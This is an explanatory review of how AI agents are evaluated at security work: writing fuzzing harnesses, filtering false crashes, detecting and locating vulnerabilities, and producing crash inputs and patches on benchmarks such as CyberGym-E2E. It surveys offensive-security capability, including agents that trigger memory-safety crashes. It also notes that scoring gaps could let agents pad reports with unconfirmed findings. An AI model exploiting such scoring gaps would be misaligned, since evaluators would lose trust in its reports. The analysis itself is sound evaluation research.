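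Fourteen of the 35 merged repairs stopped the harness from causing false crashes. The other 21 raised coverage by a median of 25%. Each gain compares one 60-second run before the repair with one after it, so the smallest, such as 2.3% in the web server httpd, could be due to chance. The agent never submitted a repair that lowered coverage. If five attempts at a repair all lowered it, the agent treated the violation as a false positive and moved on. This policy reassures maintainers, but it leaves in place any mistake that raises coverage, such as a wrong order of calls that runs extra error-handling code.

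For this reason, probably more than 9% of human-written harnesses break the two conditions. The researchers do not estimate the audit's recall. They also derived the conditions partly from mistakes in the same 586 harnesses, so the audit doesn't test whether the conditions suit code they had not seen. The maintainers' confirmations are much stronger evidence, since maintainers had no reason to accept unnecessary changes.

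Repairing two harnesses uncovered bugs in the libraries themselves. One OpenSSL harness had called functions in the wrong order. With the order corrected, it triggered an out-of-bounds read that had been in OpenSSL's code for DES, an old encryption method, for more than 25 years. A harness for tidy-html5, which cleans up web pages, had left out a required call, and adding it exposed a memory leak. An evaluator who counted only false crashes would have missed that the original harnesses hid these bugs.

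### A comparison on 100 tasks

Sheng and colleagues then selected 100 of the audited harnesses, from 39 projects, that met all four conditions and ran reliably. They hid each one, gave three systems the names of the project and target function, and compared the systems' harnesses with the hidden originals. All three systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had up to five attempts to build each harness. Each finished harness had ten short fuzzing runs.

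| Source of the harness | Productive, of 100 | Average line coverage | Average branch coverage | Cost per harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 100 | 17.7% | 17.6% | – |
| QuartetFuzz | 96 | 17.7% | 17.5% | $1.65 |
| PromeFuzz | 74 | 12.5% | 13.4% | $1.98 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 64 | 10.8% | 9.2% | $2.43 |

A harness counted as productive if it compiled and covered any of the library's code. The researchers also used an equivalence test to check whether QuartetFuzz matched the human-written harnesses. An ordinary statistical test can miss a difference because there is too little data, whereas an equivalence test checks whether the average difference is reliably smaller than a chosen margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points, QuartetFuzz passed easily on both measures, with average differences below 0.1 points.

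Equal averages can hide differences on individual tasks. QuartetFuzz's line coverage was within 2 percentage points of the original harness's on 72 tasks, more than 2 points higher on 17, and more than 2 points lower on 11. It was 8 points higher on a WebAssembly tool because it let the fuzzer switch optional features on and off. It was 4.2 points lower on harfbuzz because the human-written harness used the fuzzer's bytes to choose among more than ten library functions. A 2-point margin is also generous for a small target. Several versions of QuartetFuzz covered only 0.4% of curl with a harness for its URL parser, and a harness that covered nothing would be within 2 points of that.

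QuartetFuzz leads the other two systems mostly because more of its harnesses work at all, and an unproductive harness counts as zero in the averages. Dividing each system's average by its share of productive harnesses gives line coverage of 18.4% for QuartetFuzz and 16.9% for both PromeFuzz and OSS-Fuzz-Gen. This comparison is rough, since the systems succeeded on different tasks. PromeFuzz was also at a disadvantage because it normally writes harnesses for a whole library, so the researchers had to modify it and pick out a harness that called the right function.

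Sheng and colleagues argue that coverage is not enough, but their experiment still scored harnesses by coverage. They say they have no fully automatic checker for the four conditions. The comparison is good evidence that QuartetFuzz's extra checks do not reduce coverage, but it cannot show that QuartetFuzz's harnesses contain fewer mistakes than the other systems' harnesses.

The same limit applies to the ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced one part of QuartetFuzz and repeated the 100 tasks.

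| Version | Productive, of 100 | Average line coverage | Cost per harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96 | 17.7% | $1.65 |
| Without the hostile test inputs | 84 | 16.9% | $1.04 |
| Without the report on the library's rules | 83 | 16.2% | $1.35 |
| Without the tools for tracing function calls | 88 | 17.5% | $1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash as the harness writer | 89 | 17.5% | $1.64 |

Without the hostile inputs, 12 more harnesses compiled and ran but never reached their target. When the researchers gave five models the four conditions as a written checklist, with none of the test tools, the best result was 79 productive harnesses. Letting a model test a harness evidently helps more than telling it what a correct one looks like. The differences between the reduced versions are too small to rank the parts, especially because the researchers repeated the fuzzing but not the harness writing,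 which varied more than the fuzzing in FuzzAgent's experiments. The ablations also don't measure how each part affects false crashes, although preventing them is the main reason for the checks.

### From 115 harnesses to 42 bug reports

Sheng and colleagues used QuartetFuzz to write 115 harnesses, five for each of 23 projects. Testing them with hostile inputs and ten-minute runs caused 81 crashes. The system judged 44 of them (54%) to be false crashes caused by the harnesses, which it repaired, and the researchers reported the other 37 as library bugs. They also gave better starting inputs to 14 harnesses that had not crashed, which led to five more reports.

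The agent had designed some of the inputs to expose mistakes in its own harnesses, so the 54% does not estimate how often crashes are false in ordinary fuzzing. An outsider also cannot tell whether all 44 verdicts were right. When the agent blames a harness for a crash, it edits the harness and tries again. If a library bug caused the crash, an edit that avoids the faulty code would leave that bug unrecorded.

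Of the 42 reports, maintainers had fixed 20, confirmed nine and rejected two, and 11 were awaiting review. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 4.8% (2 of 42), which treats all 11 pending reports as correct. If all 11 were wrong, the rate would be 31% (13 of 42). Among the 31 reports with a verdict, the rate is 6.5% (2 of 31).

All 11 pending reports come from projects that had no prior arrangement with the researchers. Maintainers of those projects had answered seven of 18 reports and accepted all seven. In projects that were collaborating with the researchers or that their sponsor had chosen, maintainers accepted 22 of 24. The sponsor independently reviewed these bugs and paid $120,000 in rewards. Other people therefore judged most of the reports, although the researchers defined the conditions, built the system and adapted the competing systems. The count of 40 "real" bugs is still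 premature because 11 reports are unanswered.

### Comparing false-positive rates

Maintainers rejected 4.8% of QuartetFuzz's reports, which Sheng and colleagues call the lowest rate among model-based systems and compare with rates as high as 94% for earlier tools. The 94% comes from a different stage of the work. It is the share of 7,291 crashes that NEXZZER, an older tool that does not use a language model, itself filtered out as misuse of the library. The corresponding figure for QuartetFuzz is the 54% of crashes that it discarded.

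Applying the same rules to every system makes a comparison fairer. Lyu and colleagues did this when they tested FuzzAgent against three other systems on up to 20 libraries. They merged duplicate crashes, kept those that had passed each system's automatic filters, and checked them by hand.

| System | Crashes left after filtering | Real bugs | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 26 | 20.3% |
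| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 84 | 94.4% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 435 | 99.1% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 315 | 99.7% |

ProteusFuzz extends PromeFuzz with an agent that revises harnesses when coverage stops rising. FuzzAgent found 102 bugs in the same set of libraries, including every bug that the other three systems found, so the low share of real bugs is not explained by the libraries having few bugs left.

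PromptFuzz discards harnesses that fail a short trial but does not judge later crashes, so its 89 crashes are all the distinct ones that remained. PromeFuzz, by contrast, asks a model about each crash, and the model called 3,568 of 6,279 crash reports potential bugs. Of the 315 false ones that remained after merging duplicates, the researchers attributed 239 to facts that exist only while the program is running, like the image format in the libaom example. In another 55, PromeFuzz had looked up the wrong background information. Only 21 were cases where the model had enough evidence and misread it.

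FuzzAgent reruns each crash in a debugger. It cuts the harness down to the relevant part, reads the values in memory and looks up the library's rules for those values. If it cannot tell whether the harness broke a rule, it gathers more evidence before deciding. Of the 26 false crashes it let through, the researchers caught 20 before reporting them. In 12 of these, FuzzAgent had missed a documented rule, and in the other eight it had drawn the wrong conclusion from the evidence.

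Replacing DeepSeek V3.2 with the newer GLM-5.2 corrected 14 of those 20 verdicts. But the researchers replayed only the false crashes, and a model that attributed every crash to the harness would have corrected all 20. They would also need to replay the 102 real bugs to find out whether GLM-5.2 is more accurate or just attributes more crashes to the harness.

The systems' creators had reported much lower rates for their own tools. In the original evaluation of PromptFuzz, Lyu and colleagues counted six of 44 distinct crashes (14%) as false. They excluded eight others from that count, in which the library failed to handle unusual arguments. Including these would raise the rate to 32%, still far below the 94% in the later test. That test used a different model and newer versions of the libraries. Developers may have fixed the bugs that PromptFuzz once found, while false crashes can reappear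 whenever a model writes new harnesses.

The results for FuzzAgent and QuartetFuzz look much more alike when the comparison starts from the reports that reached maintainers.

| | QuartetFuzz | FuzzAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that reached maintainers | 42 | 108 |
| Rejected or withdrawn after their reply | 2 (4.8%) | 6 (5.6%) |
| Fixed or acknowledged | 29 | 90 |
| No favourable verdict yet | 11 | 12 |

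The difference between 4.8% and 5.6% is negligible with so few rejections. FuzzAgent reached its rate only after people removed 20 false crashes, and the paper recommends keeping that manual check.

### Filtering crashes in OSS-Fuzz-Gen

Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen often has to test internal functions because projects in OSS-Fuzz usually already have harnesses for their public ones. Amusuo and colleagues at Purdue University and Google ran it on 1,555 functions. The harnesses produced 4,835 crashes, 70% of which counted as false positives. The group then tried to reduce false positives at two points in the process.

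Before OSS-Fuzz-Gen writes a harness, a new agent works out what the target function requires. Its instructions cover how to create each argument, what values are allowed, how arguments relate to one another (such as a buffer and its stated size), and what to call before and after the function. Adding the agent made 24.2% more harnesses meet these requirements but reduced the number of crashes by only 2% to 8%.

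After a crash, a second agent examines the code that calls the function and decides whether a call to a public function could lead to the crash. This cut the number of reported crashes by 57% to 61%. Much of that reduction is probably a real improvement, given how many crashes were false to begin with. But discarding crashes only helps when they are false, so an evaluator also needs to know how many real bugs the agent discarded.

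Stricter rules for the harness involve a similar trade-off, so Amusuo and colleagues combine the two methods instead of trying to prevent every false crash in advance. In the hypothetical image library, an agent might notice that the decoder expects each block's length to match the data that follows, and write a harness that corrects the length in every file. This would prevent false crashes, but the harness could then not find the missing length check.

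### Maintainers' replies

Even a perfect record of a crash is not always enough to decide whether it is a bug. Of the six FuzzAgent reports that failed at the last stage, only one was a clear mistake in the harness. In three, maintainers said the library was behaving as intended, under rules they had never written down. For instance, a harness for the video library libvpx ran out of memory on an enormous picture, but the format allows pictures up to 65,536 pixels on each side. In the other two, maintainers treated the failure as a lack of robustness outside the scope of the current release. A different project might have accepted the same reports.

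False reports also take up time that maintainers need for real ones. Sheng and colleagues approached 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about AI-written harnesses, and 58% never replied. The paper reports that 24% were receptive and 10% refused outright, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all 50 projects (12 receptive and five refusals) or only of the 21 that replied (five receptive and two refusals).

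OpenSSL adopted a rewritten harness from QuartetFuzz for QUIC, a network protocol. The developers of PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, added crashing inputs from QuartetFuzz to their tests.

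## Discovery tests scored against labelled code and lists of known flaws

The easiest way to test vulnerability discovery is to give a model some code and compare its verdict or report with a label or a list of known flaws. The code doesn't have to compile or crash, so these tests can include access-control mistakes and code in any language. But early tests had so many wrong labels that their scores meant little.

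### Judging one function at a time

In most older tests, a model classifies a single function as vulnerable or not. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading conferences and journals, and found that 88% defined the task this way.

The datasets in these papers labelled a function as vulnerable if a security fix later changed it. But fixes often change other code too, for example to pass an extra argument to the faulty function. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, examined 50 functions that the popular Devign dataset labelled vulnerable and judged only 24% to be vulnerable. Risse and colleagues put the figure at 47%, so experts disagree about the labels too. Some datasets also contained duplicates. In one, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions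 were exact copies of training examples.

Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset to correct these problems. They labelled a function vulnerable only if the security fix changed no other function or the public description of the flaw pointed to it. They removed duplicates, trained models on the oldest 80% of the data and tested them on the newest 10%. In samples they checked by hand, 86% to 92% of the labels were right.

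Scores were much lower on the new dataset, PrimeVul. StarCoder2, an open model, was trained on an older dataset called BigVul and had an F1 of 68.3% on BigVul but 3.1% on PrimeVul. (F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low.) Training it on PrimeVul instead raised its PrimeVul score only to 18.1%.

A model can score high accuracy on PrimeVul without finding any vulnerabilities. The test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 harmless ones, so a program that always answered "not vulnerable" would be right 97.3% of the time. Ding and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the vulnerable functions a model missed if it could flag at most 0.5% of the harmless ones, and found that StarCoder2 missed about 90%.

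They also paired vulnerable functions with their repaired versions and gave credit only if a model judged both correctly. GPT-4 did so for 12.9% of the pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. It scored below chance because it called both versions vulnerable in more than half of the pairs, which earned no credit. In the roughly 120 pairs where it gave different answers, it picked the right version about 61% of the time, so it probably has a weak ability to tell the two apart.

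### What the function leaves out

Sometimes a function's code is not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. One function in TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, divides by a number its caller passes in and crashes if that number is zero. If every caller checks for zero first, there is no vulnerability.

Risse and colleagues reviewed 300 functions that three popular datasets labelled vulnerable. They agreed with the label for 151, and needed to see code outside the function to confirm each one. For 82 of 90 functions labelled harmless, they could invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable.

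To find out why models scored well anyway, they trained a simple classifier using only how often each word appeared in a function. It reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, where the best published result was 96%, and 62% on Devign, where the best was 68%. A high score on those two datasets evidently requires little understanding of code. The classifier did much worse on the third dataset, DiverseVul, where it reached 11% and the best model 48%.

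Certainty is a strict standard, though, because a suspicion is useful if it is right often enough. A reviewer who sees a function copy data without checking its length will suspect a flaw before reading the callers. The most accurate answer is that the function is dangerous unless its callers check the length, but a model gets no credit for that answer when the labels are only yes or no.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) scores findings that each explain the cause of a possible flaw and the conditions under which it would matter. The evaluator compares both with the known flaw. The paper measures effort as the average number of findings a person must examine to confirm one expected flaw. If someone reads 40 findings and confirms eight expected flaws, the average is five.

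*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that simply adding more code to the prompt as context does not solve the problem. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*. They showed four inexpensive models a vulnerable function by itself, with the functions it calls, or with the functions that call it, and counted how often each model answered "vulnerable".

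| Model | Function alone | With functions it calls | With its callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.5% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 90.7% | 83.5% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 75.6% | 54.0% | 69.2% |

The columns cover different numbers of functions because the dataset lacked callers or called functions for some of them. The largest drop still appears when the same functions are compared. On the 237 functions that GPT-4.1 Mini was given both alone and with the functions they call, its score fell from 73.8% to 54.0%.

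### Tests with no harmless code

Every function in Lira and colleagues' test was vulnerable, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100% and beat all four models.

If the test set contains no harmless functions, there can be no false positives, so precision is 1 whatever the model does and F1 reduces to 2*R*/(1 + *R*), where *R* is recall. Gemini's F1 of 99.3% therefore adds no information beyond its recall of 98.5%.

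The effect of context is hard to interpret for the same reason. A model given the callers' code may find safety checks there and answer "not vulnerable" more often. That could only lower its score on this test, even if it would prevent many false alarms on ordinary code. Lira and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms.

The models' explanations are more informative than their verdicts. A reviewer graded 986 explanations against the public record of each flaw, and 94% gave the right type, location and cause. But the models may have memorised some of these published flaws, and a model that explains real flaws well may also write convincing descriptions of flaws in code that has none.

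*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 functions, about half of them harmless. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 45.8% of the harmless functions as vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 92.3% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 43.1% of the harmless ones.

False-alarm rates like these would be a much bigger problem in real code, where vulnerable functions are rare. Suppose a model finds 90% of vulnerable functions and flags 45% of harmless ones. On PrimeVul's test set, it would raise about 630 correct alarms and 11,300 false ones, a precision of about 5%. The lowest false-alarm rate in Dahiya and colleagues' comparison was 9.7%, from a model they developed themselves. Even that rate would produce about 2,400 false alarms on PrimeVul.

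*DREA* (2026) pairs vulnerable code with its repaired version for 100 Python flaws, so a model cannot score well by always giving the same answer. It supplies the complete project for each flaw. A model also grades whether the stated reason matches the documented flaw, to catch correct verdicts given for the wrong reason.

### Finding the right files

A reviewer of a complete project first has to find the code worth examining. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tests this step separately, using 500 published flaws from 290 projects. The agent receives the project as it was just before the fix and a general description of one type of weakness. It can run up to 15 commands to search and read the code, and must then name the vulnerable files.

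The best of 27 models had an F1 of 0.229, and for 38.4% of the flaws no model named a correct file. F1 combines the precision and recall of the files a model names, so 0.229 is not the share of flaws it found. If a fix changed three files and the model names two, one of them correctly, its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.4.

The scoring probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. It counts every source file that the fix changed as vulnerable, much like the rule that mislabelled many functions in older datasets. Fifteen commands is also a tight limit for the largest projects, which contain hundreds of megabytes of files.

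The agent also examines the project after the fix, where it should name no files. Some models that were good at finding vulnerable files still named files in the fixed version. An agent that runs out of commands before answering gets full credit on the fixed version, so a good score there means little unless the agent also finds flaws before the fix. An agent can also lose credit unfairly if the fixed project contains a second flaw of the same type.

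Agents can struggle to locate a flaw even when they are given a description of it. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the title and description from a public security advisory. An agent had to identify where an attacker's input enters the program and where it does harm, each to within five lines. On the 31 hardest advisories, the best combination of model and agent scaffold succeeded on seven, and the same model in another scaffold succeeded on three. Because the agents started with a description, even a perfect score would not show that they can discover flaws without one.

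### One company's confirmed flaws

Public advisories may not resemble the flaws in a company's private code, which can depend on its own permission systems and internal libraries. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) built a test from flaws that Airbnb had confirmed and fixed in its software. The flaws were reported by outside researchers in Airbnb's bug bounty programme, security firms it had hired, and its own engineers. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri kept only reports linked to a fix in application code. Access-control flaws were heavily over-represented, so they sampled these separately from the other types, and they concede that the final mix involved some judgement.

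They used these reports in two tests. In the first, the agent reviews the code change that introduced a flaw, as it would before a release. A model proposed which change had likely introduced each flaw, and one of the researchers checked each proposal by hand, which left 40 cases. In the second, the agent reviews the repository as it stood just before the fix. A model read each report and judged whether the flaw was present before the fix and absent afterwards, and 49 cases passed this check.

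This filter resembles the paired test but uses a model's judgement instead of a crash. It probably makes the repository test easier, because it removes flaws that the model could not recognise even when given the report.

The agent under test never sees the report. It can read files, list folders and search file names for up to 60 turns. In the repository test, it starts with a list of modified files, presumably those that the fix changed. If so, it receives much of what Priyanshu and colleagues' agents had to find themselves, which could explain its much higher scores.

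GPT-5.5 then compares the agent's findings with the original report and judges whether acting on the findings would have substantially mitigated the flaw. It answers yes, no or unknown, and recall is the share of cases with a yes. Unlike the judge in SEC-bench Pro, which could read crash reports from real runs, this one has only the two written descriptions to compare.

| Model | Recall on 40 code changes | 95% interval | Recall on 49 repositories | 95% interval |
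|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 37.5–67.1% | 61.2% | 47.2–73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 20.1–48.0% | 71.4% | 57.6–82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 8.7–32.0% | 36.7% | 24.7–50.7% |

After correcting for the number of comparisons, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found only one significant difference, GPT-5.5's lead over Opus on code changes. Their list of comparisons doesn't include Sonnet against Opus on repositories, where Sonnet found 35 of the 49 flaws and Opus found 18. That difference would also be significant by the same test.

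The judge may account for part of Sonnet's low score on code changes. It returned "unknown" for seven of Sonnet's 40 cases and one of GPT-5.5's. If all eight were successes, Sonnet would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score 55%. The judge was GPT-5.5, so it also graded its own findings, and the researchers have not checked its verdicts against human verdicts on a large scale.

Each score comes from a single run, which adds to the uncertainty. *Antaeus* (2026), a study of logic flaws in whole repositories, ran each system three times. On average, general-purpose agents found a given confirmed flaw in fewer than 60% of runs.

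The researchers also tried to improve the agents' instructions by having GPT-5.5 analyse the missed cases, including the reports that described the flaws. In repeat tests on the same cases, no model found more than four additional flaws. A gain this small could be chance, and GPT-5.5 had already been given the answers.

Transcripts of the runs help explain the misses. Opus reported no flaws on 12 of the 40 code changes without opening any files. Most of these changes were small, such as a new setting or a one-line edit. The agents also had instructions to leave out doubtful problems when reviewing code changes, but to do a full audit when reviewing repositories. The two sets of scores therefore reflect different instructions as well as different tasks.

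### Flaws that do not crash

A fuzzer with a sanitizer would miss many of Airbnb's flaws. In one, a web service disclosed private messages to people who should not have seen them. An evaluator can still tell whether an agent found that flaw by comparing the agent's written account of who can see what with the confirmed report.

Even with this kind of scoring, all three models consistently missed errors in business logic, libraries with published vulnerabilities, and attacks whose data passed through several services. They also missed leaks of confidential fields, because the code did not show which fields were confidential.

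Recall depends on which flaws are on the list. The tool in *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) looks for dangerous uses of outside input. Korda and Evron argue that recall on public lists would misrepresent it, because many listed flaws are instead missing limits or violations of a specification. This is a reasonable objection to a single overall score, but they could still report recall for the types of flaw the tool is meant to find.

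Airbnb's list contains only the flaws that people had found, so Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not count unmatched findings as errors or measure precision. An agent could therefore add any number of false findings to its report without losing credit. In the private-messages case, Sonnet missed the recorded flaw but reported eight others, each a missing access check on a related part of the same service. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri present such findings as evidence that Sonnet does better than its score, but they do not report that anyone confirmed them.

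### Counting false findings too

Measuring precision requires a list so complete that an unmatched finding is probably wrong. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) prepared such lists for three web applications with deliberate flaws. Security researchers started from the published flaws and added others as they studied the applications and ran experiments, recording 108 in total. The penetration-testing agents being evaluated attack a running system as an outsider would. Each agent received the application's address but not its source code, and was scored only on its written findings.

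Matching findings to flaws is harder when an application has dozens of flaws. Two findings may describe the same flaw, and a vague finding may fit several. Conde and colleagues have GPT-5.4 Mini identify every flaw that each finding could describe. An algorithm then makes as many pairs as possible, using each finding and each flaw at most once.

Suppose finding A could describe flaw 1 or flaw 2, and finding B could describe only flaw 1. Pairing A with flaw 1 would leave B unpaired, so the algorithm pairs A with flaw 2 and B with flaw 1. A finding that fits a flaw but is left unpaired counts as a duplicate, and one that fits no flaw counts as a false positive. This rule favours vague findings, since A earns credit for flaw 2 even if the agent noticed only flaw 1.

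The researchers checked the matching against human verdicts on 50 findings, half real and half false. GPT-5.4 Mini's matching made about one mistake per run. This is more validation than the Airbnb judge received, but the sample was small. Each of the 25 real findings also matched a different flaw, so the sample contained no true duplicates and the check could not measure how well the method recognises them.

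They then ran nine combinations of agent and model three times on each application. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score, but almost one in five of its findings was false (81.2% precision). Strix, an open-source penetration-testing agent, found fewer flaws with the same model, but its precision was about 95%. Conde and colleagues suggest that a company scanning many systems might prefer Strix, because even a moderate share of false findings would create a lot of work.

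Repeating the test helped some agents more than others. Combining the findings from three runs nearly doubled Strix's recall with Sonnet, while its precision stayed relatively high. PentAGI, another open-source agent, accumulated so many false findings with the same model that its combined F0.5 (a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision) fell below its single-run average. Airbnb's scoring could not have shown this drop because it measures only recall, which can't fall when findings from extra runs are added.

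The lists for the three applications are still incomplete, so Conde and colleagues recommend that experts periodically review unmatched findings, add any real flaws and recalculate the scores. Such review is practical for a small demonstration application but much harder for a large company's code. The applications are also public, so a model may have seen descriptions of their flaws in training.

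A match shows only that two descriptions agree, which may be enough for a flaw that Airbnb had already confirmed. To find out whether Sonnet's eight additional findings were real, somebody would have to send requests to the service and see whether it returned data it should have withheld.

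## Discovery tests scored by running the program

Some discovery tests require the agent to demonstrate a flaw as well as describe it. The agent submits an input or a script, and the evaluator runs it and checks what the program does. No judge has to compare the agent's description with that of a known flaw, and the evaluator can credit flaws that nobody had listed. But the evaluator still has to decide what counts as misbehaviour and how to tell which flaw caused it.

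### From source code to a tested patch

CyberGym-E2E, which Shi and colleagues published in June 2026, tests whether an agent can find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. It contains 920 past flaws from 139 OSS-Fuzz projects, nearly all written in C or C++. The projects have a median of 1,811 files and about 613,000 lines of code. The developers' fixes typically change seven lines in a single file.

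Each task also needs unit tests, because without them an agent could stop a crash by deleting the feature that causes it. Shi and colleagues had an AI agent find each project's existing tests and get them to run. An expert then checked whether the tests exercised the vulnerable code, and rejected 26% of the candidates that reached this step.

The benchmark has two settings. In the patch-only setting, the agent receives the recorded PoC and its crash log and only has to repair the flaw. In the end-to-end setting it receives neither, and its answer goes through four checks in order:

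1. The agent's input crashes the original program.
2. The agent's patch stops that crash.
3. The project's unit tests still pass.
4. The patch also stops the crash from the recorded PoC.

An agent that passes the first three has succeeded. The fourth check only records whether it dealt with the flaw on file.

| Model | Tasks | Patch only | 1. Crash | 2. Crash stopped | 3. Tests pass (success) | 4. Recorded crash stopped |
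|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 615 | 77.4% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 615 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 21.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 615 | 58.5% | 30.2% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 615 | 77.6% | 29.6% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 920 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 39.5% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 920 | 83.0% | 47.4% | 44.3% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
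| GPT-5.4 | 920 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 22.2% |

Every model in the table ran in its own developer's agent scaffold, with limits of 90 minutes and $10 per task. The older models worked on the first 615 tasks and the newer ones on all 920, so comparisons between the two groups are approximate.

Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of the flaws when it had the PoC and crash log, but succeeded on only 19.2% of the tasks without them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 87.1% and 65.9%. Most of the remaining difficulty is in producing a crash. Once GPT-5.4 had produced one, it passed the next two checks 97% of the time, whereas almost a third of GPT-5.2-Codex's crashes failed at those checks.

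### Finding a different flaw

Only about a third of GPT-5.4's successful patches also stopped the recorded crash. In most of the other cases the agent had probably found and repaired a different flaw, although Shi and colleagues note that a single flaw can cause more than one failure. They count all these cases as successes, which is reasonable for a test of discovery because a security researcher who looks for one flaw and finds another has still succeeded.

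A different flaw may already be known, though. The benchmark takes 92 of its tasks from the document processor Ghostscript and 73 from binutils, a set of tools for compiled programs. An old version of Ghostscript could easily contain several of the other recorded Ghostscript flaws, all of which developers have since fixed.

Accepting any flaw also makes the score depend on how many flaws each program has. If an agent has an independent 22% chance of finding each flaw, it succeeds 22% of the time on a program with one flaw and 63% of the time on a program with four, although it is no better at searching.

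Whether a test counts any flaw or only the recorded one also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22 points when any flaw counts, but by less than two points when only the recorded flaw does. A model that is good at picking out the easiest flaw in a program would show this pattern. That skill is more useful to an attacker, who needs only one flaw, than to a maintainer who wants to know which flaws remain.

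The last check is also an imperfect way to identify the flaw, because it tests the patch rather than the discovery. Suppose the hypothetical image library copies blocks in two places without checking their length. An agent might find the mistake but repair only one of them. If the recorded PoC reaches the other, it still crashes the program, and the agent appears to have found a different flaw. A broad patch could also stop the recorded crash by accident, making it appear that the agent found the recorded flaw when it hadn't. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of the patches counted as successful only added a guard where the sanitizer had reported the error.

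### A ready-made harness

Agents in the end-to-end setting use an existing compiled harness instead of writing one. Their instructions direct them to the harness, tell them that the code contains a vulnerability, and list common kinds of memory error. Agents can read the harness to see how input bytes become function calls, and can test their own inputs as often as their time and money allow.

Telling the agent which harness to use makes the task considerably narrower than auditing a project from scratch. OpenSSL, for example, had 139 harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, and an agent that knows which one to use can ignore most of the library. The benchmark therefore does not measure whether an agent can pick the right part of a project to test or write a harness that reaches it. It also leaves out any flaw that no existing harness can reach.

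CyberGym-E2E also does not measure precision. Every project contains at least one flaw, so an agent never has to decide whether a program is sound, and an input that fails to crash the program only uses up time. The benchmark also does not check whether a crash comes from a mistake in the program or in the harness. Sheng and colleagues found errors in about one in eleven human-written OSS-Fuzz harnesses, and a crash caused by such an error could pass the first check.

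The paper is slightly inconsistent about what agents received. Its account of a typical successful run begins with the agent reading a description of the vulnerability, but the published end-to-end instructions don't include one. The account may be careless, but if some runs did include descriptions, the scores for those runs would be too high.

### Limits on time and money

The $10 limit affected the models very unequally because their prices differ. It stopped more than half of Opus 4.5's runs before they finished.

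| Model | Success with $1 per task | With $2 | With $5 | With $10 | With no cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 22.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% | – |

Opus 4.5 was the worst of the four models at $1 and third at $10, but without a cost limit it did better than any of the others had done at $10. Opus 4.6 also improved when Shi and colleagues removed the limit, with its success rate rising from 37.9% to 62.6%. That is close to GPT-5.4's 65.9%, and on the recorded flaw Opus 4.6 moved ahead, with 26.2% against 22.2%. A score under a $10 limit shows how much a buyer gets for $10, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do with a larger budget.

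Shi and colleagues report diminishing returns from longer runs, which holds for most of the models. Gemini 3 Pro gained 8.3 points when its time rose from 30 to 60 minutes, but only 1.8 points from the next half hour. Opus 4.5 without a cost limit gained 9.3 points and then 10.9 over the same intervals, so it would probably have found more flaws with more time.

The agent scaffold also affects how much a model can do on a given budget. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 10.6% of the tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, but on 5.4% with OpenHands. OpenHands tended to load whole files when the agent needed only a few lines, which used up the budget and the model's context window.

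Shi and colleagues also retried failed runs, giving the agent a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it had failed. This raised the success rate from 34.1% to 41.2% for Opus 4.5 (without a cost limit) and from 10.6% to 15.4% for Sonnet 4.5. They attribute the gains to the feedback, saying that agents without it tend to repeat their mistakes, but they publish no figures for repeated runs without feedback. Repetition can help even without feedback. In Conde and colleagues' tests of penetration-testing agents, combining three ordinary runs nearly doubled one agent's recall.

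### Memorised flaws and overstated claims

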